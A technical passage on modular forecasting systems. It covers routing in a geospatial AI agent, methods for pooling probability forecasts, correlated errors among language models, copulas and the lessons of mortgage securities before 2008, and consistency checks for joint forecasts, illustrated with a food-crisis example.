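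The agent's tools are grouped into "skills", which each combine the tools for one domain with written guidance. The agent sees only a skill's name and a short description until it loads the skill. An earlier version listed every tool in every request, so each new domain made all the others slightly harder to use. During the tests, the agent loaded 23 skills and called 62 different tools.

Slonim and colleagues compared four configurations:

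- Gemini alone, answering from memory.
- Gemini with basic tools: web search, Google Maps and a Python environment without internet access.
- Gemini with all the agent's skills, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last.
- The full agent, which writes a plan before it uses any geospatial tool and follows a set of rules while carrying it out.

The main test used 76 open-ended problems of the kind that specialists work on, such as mapping travel times to emergency obstetric care in Sierra Leone. For each problem, three specialists who did not know the agent's tools described how they would solve it. A language model merged their methods, and another scored each system's work against the merged method. Its scores agreed with human experts' judgments about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

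A second test had 220 questions with definite answers, grouped by how many types of tool they required. One such question asks which Nebraska county is farthest from a landmark called Carhenge and what the median age is there. The table shows the scores out of 100 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the newer of two Gemini models.

| Configuration | Expert problems | One tool type | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
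| Gemini alone | 0 | 43.7 | 44.0 | 33.9 | 35.6 |
| With basic tools | 3.3 | 51.6 | 41.8 | 35.3 | 29.4 |
| With all skills, no planning | 52.2 | 90.4 | 85.3 | 86.2 | 84.0 |
| Full agent | 62.7 | 91.2 | 85.3 | 82.0 | 89.2 |

Most of the gain came from the skills. Without them, Gemini did worse as questions required more types of tool, but with them it did about as well on questions that needed four types as on those that needed one. The size of the gain is less informative, because the judge gave credit only for work on data that a tool had retrieved, so Gemini alone was bound to score 0 on the expert problems. Google's experts also wrote the second test around the agent's own tools, and the groups for one, three and four types each came from only six to nine question templates.

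Planning and the rules that came with it added 10.5 points on the expert problems, largely by preventing a routing failure. Of the 76 problems, 35 were about natural hazards and crises, such as wildfire damage or floods. Without planning, Gemini 3.8 Flash often treated these as facts to look up. In a third of its runs on these problems, it started by loading only the web search skill. Most of those runs never reached geospatial analysis, and they scored below 10 on average.

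The full agent largely avoided this mistake and scored 66.0 on the crisis problems, up from 45.6. If the failed third of runs averaged about 10, the rest must have averaged about 63, close to the full agent's score. So a bad first choice could explain nearly the whole difference, although the problems on which the model searched the web may also have been harder.

It is unclear whether the plan itself solved the problem. Slonim and colleagues added it together with the full agent's rules, one of which tells the agent not to fall back on web search when a dedicated data source is available. That rule alone might have been enough.

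With the older Gemini 3.1 Pro, the full agent scored 47.6 on the expert problems, slightly below the 50.8 it scored without planning. Slonim and colleagues suggest that this model followed its plan too closely. The agent writes the plan from brief descriptions of the tools, before it has seen any data, so the plan cannot include every step. The specialists' methods often contained steps that the problem did not mention, such as excluding lakes when measuring land for building. Flash more often departed from the plan and wrote its own code, running Python 5.4 times per problem, compared with 3.0 for Pro. Pro also followed the limits on repeated calls to the same tool more strictly.

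Pro may also have made fewer mistakes for planning to fix. Without planning, it searched the web 2.6 times per problem, compared with 7.0 for Flash, which suggests that it made the look-up mistake less often. The two models differ in size, generation and default thinking time, so the test cannot show which difference matters.

Web search is sometimes the right choice. Another test in the evaluation had 140 yes-or-no questions based on articles from NASA's Earth Observatory. Pro with basic tools got 96.7% right, while the full agent got 89.5%. The answers were already in the published articles, but the agent often tried to work them out again from satellite data and ran into errors.

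These results concern analysis more than forecasting. The agent loaded its weather-forecasting skill for fewer than 3% of the expert problems, and the judge graded the method, not whether the final answer was correct. But they do show that an orchestrator can fail to use the right module even when it is available.

### How routing fails, and which failures are visible

A forecast of 14% looks the same whichever modules produced it, so people usually have to look elsewhere for signs of a routing failure.

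| Failure | Example from the food-crisis system | Where people can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong module | A question about grain rotting in a port goes to the harvest module | In the log of calls, if the reader knows which module was right |
| Missing module | The router uses weather, harvests and trade but leaves out politics | In the log; a fixed program may also stop because an input is missing |
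| No module covers the question | An epidemic closes the ports, and there is no health module | Nowhere, unless the router can decline to answer |
| A few overused experts | Nearly every question goes to the trade module | In counts of use over many questions |
| Unfamiliar wording | The router knows "food crisis" but not "hungry season" | In the log, if someone asks the same question in other words |

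A missing module can be harder to notice when the orchestrator is a language model than when it is ordinary code. If the politics module's forecast of export bans never arrives, a fixed program can stop and report an error, but a language model can supply a plausible figure from its general knowledge and continue.

The softmax gate can't detect when no module covers a question. If we subtract 10 from all four scores in the earlier example, so that every expert looks like a very poor match, the values of p stay the same because the change cancels out of the fraction. The gate will still pick two experts and give them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. To avoid this, developers can add a "none of these" option or require a minimum score before the softmax step.

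By default, Google's agent is instructed to stop when it lacks a tool or dataset it needs. Slonim and colleagues turned this off for the tests by asking for a "best effort", which meant the agent should find the closest substitute and report it. Readers can then see, for example, that the agent used the population of a whole district instead of the population of the flooded area.

Gemini with only basic tools was much worse at recognising when it could not answer a question. In early runs, it kept trying to reach outside services from a Python environment with no internet access, or rewording searches for data that nobody had published, until it ran out of time or calls. Slonim and colleagues had to tell it that Python was offline and limit it to 25 searches. This kind of failure is at least easy to notice, because the run is expensive and produces no answer.

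Overuse of some models is easy to measure, but a router that uses all of them evenly may still choose badly. A router that assigned tokens at random would have nearly perfect balance.

Unfamiliar wording is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those in its training. Developers can test for it by rephrasing each question several ways and checking whether the router picks the same modules. Some sensitivity to wording is deliberate. For example, ChatGPT's router switched to the reasoning model when a user wrote "think hard about this".

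Users can rarely see the logs, so they depend on what the product shows them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* states that users who selected the reasoning model by hand always saw a trace of its reasoning, but when ChatGPT switched to that model by itself, it did not always show the trace if the reasoning was brief.

Developers can measure the router's wrong and missing choices by running every module on a sample of questions with known outcomes and counting how often the router passed over a better module. This takes more computation than normal use, but it separates the router's mistakes from the modules'. The same test could show why ThinkTank-ME did badly with one country expert per question.

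## Combining several forecasts of the same thing

A router can send the same question to several models, which will usually give different answers. Suppose three models forecast whether the harvest will fail. A crop simulation gives 5%, a statistical model of past yields gives 20%, and a language model that reads news reports gives 40%. The aggregator has to turn these into one probability. Combining forecasts of different events, such as a failed harvest and an export ban, is a separate problem, because the combined probability depends on how often the events happen together.

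### Three ways to pool probabilities

The linear pool is an average of the probabilities, with or without weights. With equal weights, it gives (0.05 + 0.20 + 0.40) / 3 = 21.7%.

The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds, where the odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p). The three forecasts have odds of 1/19, 1/4 and 2/3. Averaging their logarithms is the same as taking the cube root of their product, which gives odds of about 1 to 4.85, or a probability of 17.1%. This is lower than the linear pool's result because logarithms stretch the differences between very small odds, so the 5% forecast has more influence. That can be a weakness, because if the crop simulation gave 0%, the logarithmic pool would also give 0%, even if the other two models gave 90%.

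Extremising moves a pooled probability away from 50%, usually by multiplying the logarithm of its odds by a number d greater than 1. With d = √3 (about 1.73), extremising lowers the logarithmic pool from 17.1% to 6.1% and the linear pool from 21.7% to 9.7%.

The case for extremising is that forecasters often have different evidence. Suppose an event has a 50% chance before anyone looks at the evidence, and two models with independent evidence each give it 70%. Each model's evidence raises the odds from 1 to 7/3. Together, the evidence raises the odds to (7/3)², or about 5.4, which is a probability of 84%. Both pools still give 70%, which would be right if the two models had based their forecasts on the same article.

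For rare events, the same reasoning can move the combined forecast towards 50%. Suppose the harvest fails in 10% of years, and two models with independent evidence both give 20%. Each model's evidence raises the odds from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. Together, the evidence raises the odds to 0.56, or a probability of 36%. Extremising with d = √3 would lower the forecast from 20% to 8%. A food-crisis system should therefore push its forecasts away from the usual rate of crises, not away from 50%.

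Averaging helps even without extremising. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use an exact identity in which the squared error of an averaged forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus their average squared distance from the averaged forecast. If the harvest does not fail, the three models have an average squared error of 0.068 and an average squared distance of 0.021, so the linear pool's error is 0.047. The pool's error can never exceed its members' average error, but it can exceed that of the best member, as it does here, where the crop simulation alone would have had an error of 0.0025.

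### The best weights for two forecasts

It seems natural to give a more accurate model more weight. Bates and Granger worked out how much more in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969). They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set.

Suppose that two models forecast the size of the harvest in millions of tonnes. Both are unbiased, meaning that their errors e₁ and e₂ average zero over many forecasts. The errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and correlation ρ. If the first forecast has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the combined error is we₁ + (1 − w)e₂, and its variance is

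V = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂.

The variance is lowest where its derivative with respect to w is zero:

2wσ₁² − 2(1 − w)σ₂² + 2(1 − 2w)ρσ₁σ₂ = 0.

Solving for w gives

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

Suppose two forecasts have error variances of 4 and 9, so that their typical errors are 2 and 3 million tonnes. If the errors are uncorrelated, the best weight for the first forecast is 9/13, or 0.69, and the combined variance is about 2.77, which is 31% lower than the first forecast's variance. If the correlation is 0.6, the best weight is 0.93 and the combined variance is about 3.97, so the combination is almost no better than the first forecast alone.

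If the two models' errors are uncorrelated, a simple average has a variance of 3.25, which is lower than the better model's 4. If the correlation is 0.6, the average has a variance of 5.05, so averaging in the weaker model makes the forecast worse. Above a correlation of 2/3, the best weight for the weaker model is negative, because its main use is to help subtract the error that both models share.

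### Why a simple average is hard to beat

Nobody knows the true variances and correlation, so developers have to estimate them from past errors. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of research and finds that simple averages often beat weights based on such estimates. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. In the M4 forecasting competition, for example, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly series.

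*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) credits the economists Smith and Wallis with one explanation of why a simple average of forecasts can be more accurate than one with estimated weights. When the best weights are close to equal, they improve little on a simple average, and errors in estimating them can more than cancel that gain. Suppose two uncorrelated forecasts have error variances of 4 and 5. The best weight for the first is 0.56, which gives a combined variance of 2.22, while equal weights give 2.25. A weight estimated from 25 past forecasts will typically be off by about 0.1. This raises the variance to about 2.31 on average, which is higher than with equal weights.

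Collecting 25 forecasts of a yearly harvest takes 25 years, and the model that was more accurate in the first decade may not be the more accurate one now. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) mentions such changes in relative accuracy as another reason why estimated weights are unreliable. The problem also grows with the number of models, since combining ten models requires estimating 10 variances and 45 correlations.

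Estimated weights make more sense when the models differ greatly in accuracy or when there are many past forecasts to learn from, and both were true of a recent modular system.

### FACTS-MAS: weights from past skill

Karthikeyan, Bid and Pan (2026), in *FACTS-MAS*, forecast the number of homes for sale in 15 US metropolitan areas 4, 8 and 13 weeks ahead. They divided the evidence into five channels, each with its own model, which they call an agent:

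- The temporal channel uses the recent history of the series.
- The exogenous channel uses mortgage rates, the federal funds rate, consumer prices and unemployment.
- The seasonal channel uses the usual pattern over the year.
- The structural channel uses lasting features of each area, such as population and income.
- The event channel uses official disaster declarations, which a language model rates for severity.

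Every agent has to meet the same output contract, an interface in the sense used earlier. Each agent returns its name, the area, the date of the forecast, the number of weeks ahead, exactly one value for each of those weeks and, optionally, a confidence level. Developers can therefore replace the model in one channel without changing the rest of the system.

The system scores each agent against a forecast that repeats the last observed value. If the agent's percentage error on a past forecast is e and the last-value forecast's is b, the agent's skill is 1 − e/b. An agent with half the error has a skill of 0.5, and one that copies the last value has a skill of 0. An earlier version used raw error and sometimes gave the exogenous channel as much weight as better channels, because the exogenous channel's forecasts stayed close to the last value. The system takes the median skill over a two-year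 validation period because a few weeks in which b is almost zero can badly distort the mean.

The system then divides each median skill by a constant τ and turns the results into weights with the softmax function, as the gate in a mixture of experts does with its scores. A smaller τ gives the best agent more weight. Karthikeyan and colleagues set τ to 0.05 by hand, so skills of 0.5, 0.4 and 0 give weights of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.00004. The final forecast is the weighted average of the agents' forecasts.

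The system also credits each channel with part of the forecast change. If yₜ is the last observed value, ŷₖ is agent k's forecast and wₖ is its weight, the channel's contribution is

Cₖ = wₖ(ŷₖ − yₜ).

Suppose an area has 10,000 homes for sale. The temporal agent forecasts 10,500 with a weight of 0.88, and the seasonal agent forecasts 11,000 with a weight of 0.12. Multiplying each agent's forecast rise by its weight gives contributions of 440 and 120, which add up to the combined forecast rise of 560. A channel that repeats the last value contributes nothing. These contributions show how the system reached its forecast, but not what causes homes to come onto the market.

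The table shows the average percentage error. The backtest covers six periods between 2021 and 2025. For the holdout, Karthikeyan and colleagues fixed the system, hypotheses and statistical tests before looking at any data from after 21 February 2026.

| Method | Backtest: 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 13 weeks | Holdout: 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 4.19 | 7.23 | 10.81 | 3.12 | 5.45 | 8.44 |
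| TimesFM 2.5 | 2.36 | 4.86 | 8.27 | 1.41 | 2.60 | 4.46 |
| Language model reasoning step by step | – | – | – | 1.26 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Adjusted exponential smoothing alone | 1.97 | 3.61 | 5.66 | 1.14 | 1.94 | 3.08 |
| FACTS-MAS | 2.12 | 3.62 | 5.73 | 1.24 | 1.93 | 3.05 |

FACTS-MAS roughly halved the error of the last-value forecast in the backtest and did even better in the holdout. Its lead over the language model was not statistically significant. Part of the gain over the last-value forecast arises because the housing company Zillow publishes this series as a four-week average, which is easier to forecast. On the unsmoothed series, the 4-week improvement in the backtest was 24% instead of 50%.

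Karthikeyan and colleagues retired two of the five channels because, at their best settings, both only repeated the last value. In the event channel, the error rose steadily with the size of the adjustment for disasters, and an adjustment of zero worked best in all six periods. The structural channel moved each area towards the number of homes that its population and other features implied, and again the best amount of movement was zero. The exogenous channel stayed but received almost no weight.

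A single model did as well as the whole FACTS-MAS system. It removes the seasonal pattern, fits a trend that gradually flattens out, and puts the seasonal pattern back. It was statistically equivalent to FACTS-MAS at 8 weeks and slightly better at 4 weeks in both the backtest and the holdout. The 13-week holdout had too few forecast dates for a firm conclusion. In a second test, on unemployment claims, a similar single model also did slightly better than the combination.

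The tie is unsurprising, because FACTS-MAS uses this same model as its temporal agent at 8 and 13 weeks and gives it over 90% of the weight. An earlier version of FACTS-MAS kept the trend and the seasonal pattern in separate channels and averaged their forecasts. Its error at 8 weeks was about 4.5%, compared with 3.6% for the single model, which includes both.

A likely reason is that trend and season are parts of one forecast, not rival forecasts. If the trend adds 4% and the season adds 6%, the number of homes should rise by about 10%, but any average of the two gives at most 6%. The same mistake is easy to make in the food-crisis system. If one module considers only drought and another considers only crop disease, averaging their estimates of the lost harvest would understate the loss when both strike.

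### A supervisor that investigates disagreements

Language models can also explain their forecasts, so an aggregator can look at why the forecasts differ. In *AIA Forecaster*, ten agents research the same question independently. A supervising language model reads their reasoning and lists the points of disagreement, such as how often similar events have happened. It then searches for information that could settle them, writes a new forecast, and rates its confidence that the change is an improvement as high, medium or low. The system uses the new forecast only if the confidence is high. Otherwise it keeps the simple average of the agents' forecasts.

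The report compares several ways to combine the ten forecasts on a set of ForecastBench questions:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| A language model picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| One forecast chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| A language model reads all ten and writes its own | 0.1168 |
| Simple average | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor that searches | 0.1125 |
| Simple average, then extremised with d = √3 | 0.1076 |

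A language model that only read the ten forecasts did worse than their simple average, because it gave too much weight to outliers. The supervisor did better than the average, which suggests the benefit came from new information and the rule about confidence. But the gain was only 0.0015, and extremising, which takes one line of code, gained about four times as much.

Extremising probably worked so well because language models hedge. The report's example is a model that forecasts 60% when 85% would be right. But the best value of d is hard to learn. When the developers fitted it to questions from a different benchmark, the score was 0.1104, worse than with the fixed value of √3.

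Mixing in the system's forecasts also improved forecasts that were better than its own. On 1,610 questions from a prediction market, the system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111 (lower is better). A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106. As in Bates and Granger's formula, a weaker forecast can help if its errors differ enough from those of the stronger one.

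### Pooling weaker language models

In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two weaker language models can match a stronger one. They sorted 70 models from ForecastBench into 16 overlapping groups, each made up of models that had answered the same questions. In each group they set aside the most accurate model and paired up the rest, which gave 1,121 pairs in total. They used half of the questions to learn a weight for each model and the other half to test the pair.

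With learned weights in a linear pool, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the best model in 11 of the 16 groups, and came within 5% of its Brier score in all 16. These counts overstate what a developer could expect, because the best pair was identified from results on the test questions, and a group can contain over a hundred pairs. A developer has to choose one in advance. With learned weights, 28% of all pairs matched or beat the best model, compared with 6% with a simple average.

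Pooling more than two models helped little. The number of successful groups was 11 with two models, 12 with three, and 11 with four or five.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, also found that learned weights beat simple pools. He asked 15 language models about 254 prediction-market questions, then trained the aggregators on older questions and tested them on 94 that resolved after all the models' training data ended. A simple logistic regression did better than every individual model and every classical pool, and about as well as a neural network.

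Two differences probably explain why these results seem to contradict the forecast combination puzzle. Peng and colleagues had at least 500 questions for learning each pair's weights, far more than a yearly series provides. Their weights also did not have to add up to 1, so they could correct a shared bias as well as favour the better model. For example, if both models give probabilities that are too high, weights of 0.4 and 0.4 will lower the result, which an ordinary average cannot do. Peng and colleagues report that correcting each model separately does not generally explain the gains, so the combination itself also matters.

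Pooling does not always help. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared models in a contest to predict the success of new ventures. Every combination it tried, including an average of the top three models and an average of all 20, did worse than the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### When language models make the same mistakes

All of these methods work best when the models make different mistakes. If N forecasts are equally accurate and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as an average of

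N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent forecasts. As N grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand models are worth less than two independent ones.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured these correlations in four small language models. Copies of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Different models had an average correlation of 0.40, so ten of them would be worth about 2.2. The questions tested common misconceptions, not future events, which may have made the models look more alike than they would in forecasting. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap on numerical estimates, with correlations of 0.91 for the same model and 0.59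 for different ones.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 forecasting questions to three models from different companies: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three models together were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

This figure probably overstates how often the models misjudged the same questions. Spiro defines an error as the probability minus the outcome. If two models correctly give an event a 20% chance and it happens, both have an error of −0.8, although neither made a mistake. The models also answered without searching for news, so they could not find different evidence.

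The problem of shared errors may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random guessing would give 33%. The rate was higher for models from the same company. It was also higher for more accurate models, even from different companies.

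Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. That is only 17 problems, so the exact ratio is uncertain. When every model fails on a problem, any router or vote that selects one of their answers fails too.

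Many modular systems share a base model, either because one language model plays every role or because developers fine-tuned copies of it, as in ThinkTank-ME. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows what this does to an average. Suppose that several agents read the same evidence. The evidence itself is misleading to some degree, which adds a variance of σ² to every agent's error. Each agent also misreads it, which adds a variance of ν², and a share γ of this misreading is common to all of them. However many agents there are, the variance of their average can't fall below

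σ² + γν².

For example, let σ² be 1, ν² be 3 and γ be 0.5. One agent has an error variance of 4 and ten agents combined have 2.65, but adding more agents can't bring it below 2.5. If the agents misread the evidence independently, the error variance for ten would be 1.3. They would need different evidence to get below 1.

Giving copies of one model different roles may help somewhat. Begin and colleagues told ten copies of Llama to answer in different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, which lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.60 to 0.44. This was nearly as low as the correlation from mixing two different models, although accuracy did not clearly improve. Giving agents different evidence seems to help too. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which agents with separate evidence were less prone to herding than agents that shared it. Separate evidence may be why averaging worked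 in the AIA Forecaster, whose ten agents each ran their own searches.

Combining different models can improve forecasts more than choosing the most accurate ones. Aitchison and colleagues tested every way to divide five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one model, on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament. The best combination used four different models. Removing Grok 4, which was only third in accuracy, lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. The study was small and used the same questions to choose the best combination and to score it, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers.

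For the harvest forecast, adding a crop simulation is therefore likely to help more than adding a second language model, even if the simulation is slightly less accurate. If the system uses several copies of one model, the aggregator should treat their agreement as little more evidence than a single copy's forecast. In particular, it should not extremise the combined forecast as if each copy brought new evidence.

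## Forecasting events that span several domains

Pooling cannot give the probability that different events happen together, such as a drought at home and an export ban by a neighbour. Even correct forecasts of each event do not determine that probability.

### Why two correct forecasts are not enough

Suppose the weather module gives a 10% chance of drought, and the politics module gives a 10% chance that a neighbouring country will ban exports. If the two events are independent, the chance of both is 1%. The chance is higher if droughts tend to hit both countries at once and make an export ban more likely.

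To measure how closely the events are connected, we can give each one an indicator, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If both events have probability p and their indicators have correlation ρ, then

P(both) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%. For other values of ρ, the joint probability could be anything from 0%, if the events never coincide, to 10%, if they always do.

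The table shows how this affects the final forecast if a crisis follows in 80% of years with both events and 5% of all other years.

| How the events are related | Chance of both | Chance of a food crisis |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0% | 5.0% |
| They are independent | 1% | 5.8% |
| Their indicators have a correlation of 0.5 | 5.5% | 9.1% |
| They always coincide | 10% | 12.5% |

Both modules could be perfectly calibrated in every row, so developers who tested them one at a time would never find the difference.

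*ParlayMarket* (2026), which proposes a prediction market for combinations of events, points out that M yes-or-no events have 2^M possible joint outcomes. Ten events have 1,024 joint outcomes, but ten modules that each forecast one event supply only ten probabilities. Adding the correlations of all 45 pairs would still not determine the probability of every joint outcome. For example, if three events each have a 50% chance and every pair is independent, the chance that all three happen can be as low as zero or as high as 25%.

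### Copulas and tail dependence

Many modules forecast quantities, such as rainfall or prices, instead of yes-or-no events. In 1959, the mathematician Abe Sklar proved that any joint distribution of several quantities can be split into the separate distribution of each quantity and a function called a copula, which describes only how the quantities depend on one another.

A copula gives the probability of each combination of ranks, so a one-in-ten drought and a one-in-ten price rise count as equally extreme, whatever their units. If the quantities are continuous, their joint distribution has exactly one copula. The modules in a forecasting system supply only the separate distributions, so someone has to supply the copula.

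The most common choice is the Gaussian copula, which has the same dependence as a multivariate normal distribution and needs one correlation for each pair of quantities. With a correlation of 0.5, it gives a 3.2% chance that two one-in-ten events coincide. This is lower than the 5.5% above because the 0.5 describes the underlying quantities, such as rainfall and the neighbour's grain stocks, rather than the yes-or-no events. An interface that passes on a correlation therefore has to specify which quantities or events it relates.

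Copulas with the same correlation can give different probabilities of extremes occurring together. Tail dependence is the probability that one quantity is extreme given that another is, in the limit as the extremes become rarer. Under a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5, a one-in-ten drought coincides with a one-in-ten price rise 32% of the time. This probability falls to 13% for one-in-a-hundred events and about 5% for one-in-a-thousand events, and its limit is zero. Under a Student t copula with the same correlation and four degrees of freedom, the limit is about 25%.

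Past data often contain too few extreme events to show which copula is right. Fifty years of harvests include only about five once-in-a-decade droughts, and probably no once-in-a-century drought.

### Mortgage securities before 2008

Investment banks faced the same choice when they priced collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools many loans or bonds and sells claims of different seniority on them. Junior investors take the first losses, so senior investors lose money only if many loans default together. In *On Default Correlation* (2000), David X. Li showed how to model those defaults with a Gaussian copula. The simplest version used the same correlation for every pair of loans.

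The correlation assumed between loans matters a great deal to senior investors. Take a very large pool in which each loan has a 5% chance of default. Under the Gaussian copula, the chance that more than a fifth of the loans default is about 0.4% with a correlation of 0.1 and about 4.3% with a correlation of 0.3, although the forecast for each loan is the same.

When US house prices fell across the country, mortgages defaulted together far more often than the models had implied, and many top-rated securities lost much of their value. People disagree about how far the formula was to blame. The journalist Felix Salmon presented it in a 2009 *Wired* article as the formula that killed Wall Street. His main objection was that bankers estimated the correlation from a few years of market prices, when house prices had mostly risen.

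The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears interviewed people who had worked in these markets and reported in 2014 that many modellers had known the formula's faults and criticised it openly. The modellers kept using it because their firms relied on it to communicate, control risk and set bonuses.

In an earlier study, from 2011, MacKenzie puts more weight on how the rating agencies divided their work. Banks had built many CDOs out of mortgage-backed securities, which are claims on pools of mortgages. One group at an agency rated the mortgage securities, and a separate group then rated the CDO. MacKenzie argues that this two-stage process let banks profit by repackaging risky securities, which concentrated the losses.

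MacKenzie's explanation seems most relevant to modular forecasting, because each group did a defined job and neither was responsible for what all the mortgages had in common. A copula with tail dependence would have helped, but so would a higher correlation in the ordinary Gaussian copula, as the loan pool example shows.

### Compound climate events

Climate scientists have a similar problem with hazards that occur together. In *Future climate risk from compound events*, Zscheischler, Westra and colleagues (2018) define a compound event as a combination of climate drivers and hazards that leads to a significant impact. They warn that traditional risk assessments may underestimate the risk because they usually consider one driver or hazard at a time.

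Heat and drought are a good example. Dry soil has little water to evaporate, so more of the sun's energy heats the air. Zscheischler and Seneviratne showed in 2017 that hot summers and dry summers coincide much more often than they would if they were independent.

The error grows as the events become more extreme. If heat and dryness have a correlation of 0.5 and a Gaussian copula, multiplying their separate probabilities understates the joint risk by a factor of about three for one-in-ten events and about 13 for one-in-a-hundred events. With tail dependence, the second factor would be higher.

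A model of the whole atmosphere does not fully solve this problem. In *Risks of Synchronized Low Yields Are Underestimated in Climate and Crop Model Projections* (2023), Kornhuber and colleagues studied summers in which a strongly meandering jet stream brings extreme weather to several farming regions at once. Climate models reproduced the wind patterns well but mostly underestimated the resulting surface weather and crop losses. The weather module in the food-crisis system could therefore correctly forecast the cause of several harvest failures, while the system still underestimated how many would happen together.

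### Linking the modules in a causal network

Developers can model why the events coincide instead of choosing a copula. In a Bayesian network, each event or quantity is a node, and arrows run to it from the nodes that directly influence it. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of those nodes' values. The probability of a joint outcome is the product of the matching entries, one from each table.

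For example, developers could draw an arrow from drought to export ban. If the neighbour bans exports in 55% of drought years and 5% of other years, the overall chance of a ban is 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 10%, as before. The chance of both a drought and a ban is 0.1 × 0.55 = 5.5%. An expert on the region can probably estimate the chance of a ban in a drought year more easily than a correlation of 0.5.

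A network also needs far fewer numbers than a full joint distribution. If ten yes-or-no events each have at most two direct influences, 40 probabilities are enough, compared with 1,023 for the full distribution. The network needs fewer because it omits arrows between some events. Each missing arrow is an assumption that two events do not influence each other directly, and if that assumption is wrong, the joint forecast can be wrong too.

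Researchers have drawn such diagrams for food insecurity. *Credit Access is Associated with Improved Food Security* (2026) presents one for Somalia that links climate, economic and social factors to the share of people in IPC phase 3 or worse, the scale used to define a crisis in the food-crisis example. Its arrows come from expert knowledge and earlier studies, so they represent assumptions that the data may not have confirmed. *DiSH-trend* (2021) describes a causal model of the Ethiopian region of Oromia with 49 arrows connecting 31 nodes, which include conflict, locusts, coronavirus and food aid.

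The probability tables in a Bayesian network can become unmanageable. The DiSH-trend model, which is not a Bayesian network, divides each quantity into 11 levels. In a Bayesian network with the same levels, a node with three influences would need a table with 11³ = 1,331 rows, and too few food crises have occurred to fill it from past data. Developers would have to use a simpler formula or ask experts.

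Asking experts also takes time. *Customised Structural Elicitation* (2018), which also uses food insecurity as its example, describes designing a custom network as usually labour-intensive and mathematically demanding. Experts have to agree on what each node means, such as whether "disposable income" covers all income or only what a neighbourhood can spend on food. An ordinary Bayesian network also cannot contain loops, so if export bans raise prices and rising prices lead to more bans, the network needs separate nodes for each week or month.

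### Checking for contradictory probabilities

Developers can look for mistakes in joint forecasts without waiting for the outcomes. Suppose a system forecasts a 10% chance of drought, a 55% chance of an export ban if there is a drought, and a 1% chance of both. At least one of these numbers is wrong, because the first two imply a 5.5% chance of both.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues turned ten such rules into automatic tests. One rule requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%. Another requires P(A) × P(B if A) to equal P(A and B), as in the drought example. The team measured each contradiction by treating the forecasts as prices and calculating the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. A set of forecasts failed if it was at least as contradictory as giving an event 50% and its opposite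 60%.

OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, failed the test of opposites on 58% of the sets based on prediction-market questions and the conditional test on 41%. Across the forecasters in the study, those that did worse on the conditional test tended to be less accurate. Failures on that test had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.92 on the prediction-market questions and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. The test of opposites was a poor guide to accuracy, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters, and that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

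Newer models still give probabilities that contradict each other. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities of various stock returns. They calculated the smallest correction that would remove all the contradictions, measured by the largest change to any one probability. The average correction ranged from 0.2 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216.

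Joint events made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts less consistent. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks moving together, the correction needed to make the forecasts consistent grew by 0.24 points on average. Adding questions can only increase this measure, so they also compared sets with the same number of questions. Forecasts were again less consistent for the sets with closer logical links.

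Asking the model about all 14 possible events for one stock on one day in a single request nearly eliminated the contradictions. In a modular system, each module usually answers separately, as the model did when it produced the contradictions. Asking one forecaster related questions together might therefore help, although this test covered only one model and one domain.

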